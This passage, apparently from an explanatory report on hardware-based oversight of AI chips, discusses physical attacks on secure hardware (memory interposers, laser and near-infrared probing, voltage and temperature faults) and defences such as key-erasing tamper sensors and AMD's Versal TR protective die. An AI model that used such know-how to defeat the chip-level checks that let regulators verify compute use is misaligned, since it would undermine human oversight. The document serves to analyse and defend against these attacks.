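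AMD has made at least one exception. In December 2025 it released fixes, as an extra layer of defence, for a flaw that also requires physical access, described in AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. That flaw was in firmware, which AMD can replace, whereas the memory attacks exploit the design of the hardware.

The vendors' position is reasonable if the servers are in a locked building with honest staff. But KU Leuven (2025), the university behind Battering RAM, says an attacker could reach a motherboard through maintenance workers or government surveillance, and that the attack leaves no trace. A regulator who doubts the operator has to assume that the operator's technicians could carry out the attack.

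Accelerators with high-bandwidth memory are probably harder to attack in this way, because the memory is in the same package as the cores and there is no slot for an interposer. ServeTheHome reports that AMD's Versal Premium Gen 2 chips can also have DRAM inside the package, with encryption that is always on. An attacker would have to open the package to reach that memory.

### Sensors that erase the key

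An owner has time to try to read the chip's signing key. The usual defence is for the chip to detect tampering and destroy the key first. In the flexHEG design, sensors in the sealed enclosure would trigger circuits that wipe all secrets from both the AI chip and the processor that checks it. Petrie and colleagues also suggest an optional second response that permanently disables the AI chip by burning many tiny fuses.

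Erasing the key prevents the owner from using it to forge signatures. The registered chip may still compute, but the verifier sees that it has stopped signing. Whether the owner can still use the chip for forbidden work depends on the second response, or on a rule that the chip needs regular licences.

Petrie and colleagues want the sensors and erasing circuits kept separate from the updateable processor, so that nobody can trigger them remotely. Otherwise a malicious update could destroy every chip at once. The circuits also need constant power, because an owner could unplug the chip before opening it, so O'Gara and colleagues list a secure power source among the components to develop.

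False triggers limit how sensitive the sensors can be. If vibration or heat set them off in one chip in a thousand each year, an operator with 10,000 chips would lose ten a year. Less sensitive sensors would save those chips but let an attacker do more without triggering a sensor.

Some attackers force the chip outside its normal voltage or temperature range, without opening the enclosure, to try to cause an error they can exploit. FIPS 140-3, a US standard for cryptographic hardware, covers this at level 4, its highest level. AMD's *Physical Security* explains that such hardware should stay secure even outside its normal operating range.

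### A protective die on AMD's Versal chips

On 12 November 2026, AMD announced its Versal TR (tamper-resistant) chips, which combine processors with reprogrammable logic (TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* carries the press release). AMD builds a physical defence into the package by bonding a second die, full of sensors, to the back of the main one. According to Sugue (2026), in *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security*, this die covers the whole back of the chip, and the chip won't start if someone tampers with the die or removes it.

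The back needs protection because most high-performance chips sit face down in their package, with bare silicon on top. TechRadar explains that near-infrared light passes through silicon, so an attacker with laboratory equipment can watch the circuits at work or disturb them with a laser. Until now, customers worried about this have had to build their own enclosures. AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port*, a bulletin about older chips, advised them to do so.

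AMD also mentions but has not explained a "cryptographic binding" between the two dies. TechRadar takes it to mean that the main die recognises its own protective die, so that an attacker can't fit a substitute. The chips also have better detectors for sudden changes in supply voltage, including changes that affect two power lines at once.

AMD states in a footnote to its announcement that "tamper-resistant" does not mean "tamper-proof", and that the protection covers only specified methods of physical attack. Samples are due in the second half of 2027, so nobody outside the company can test the claims before then. The French research institute CEA-Leti showed a shield for the back of a chip as early as 2017, but cost has kept such shields rare.

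The three Versal TR chips belong to AMD's AI Edge series and are not meant for training large models in data centres. The intended buyers are in defence, critical infrastructure, financial technology and data-centre networking. Networking is the use closest to a safety monitor, because a monitor on a separate card could in principle run on a chip like this and keep its signing key there. The announcement does not change AMD's position on physical attacks against EPYC servers.

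The same shield would be harder to put on a training accelerator because, like a stacked monitor die, it would sit between the cores and the cooler.
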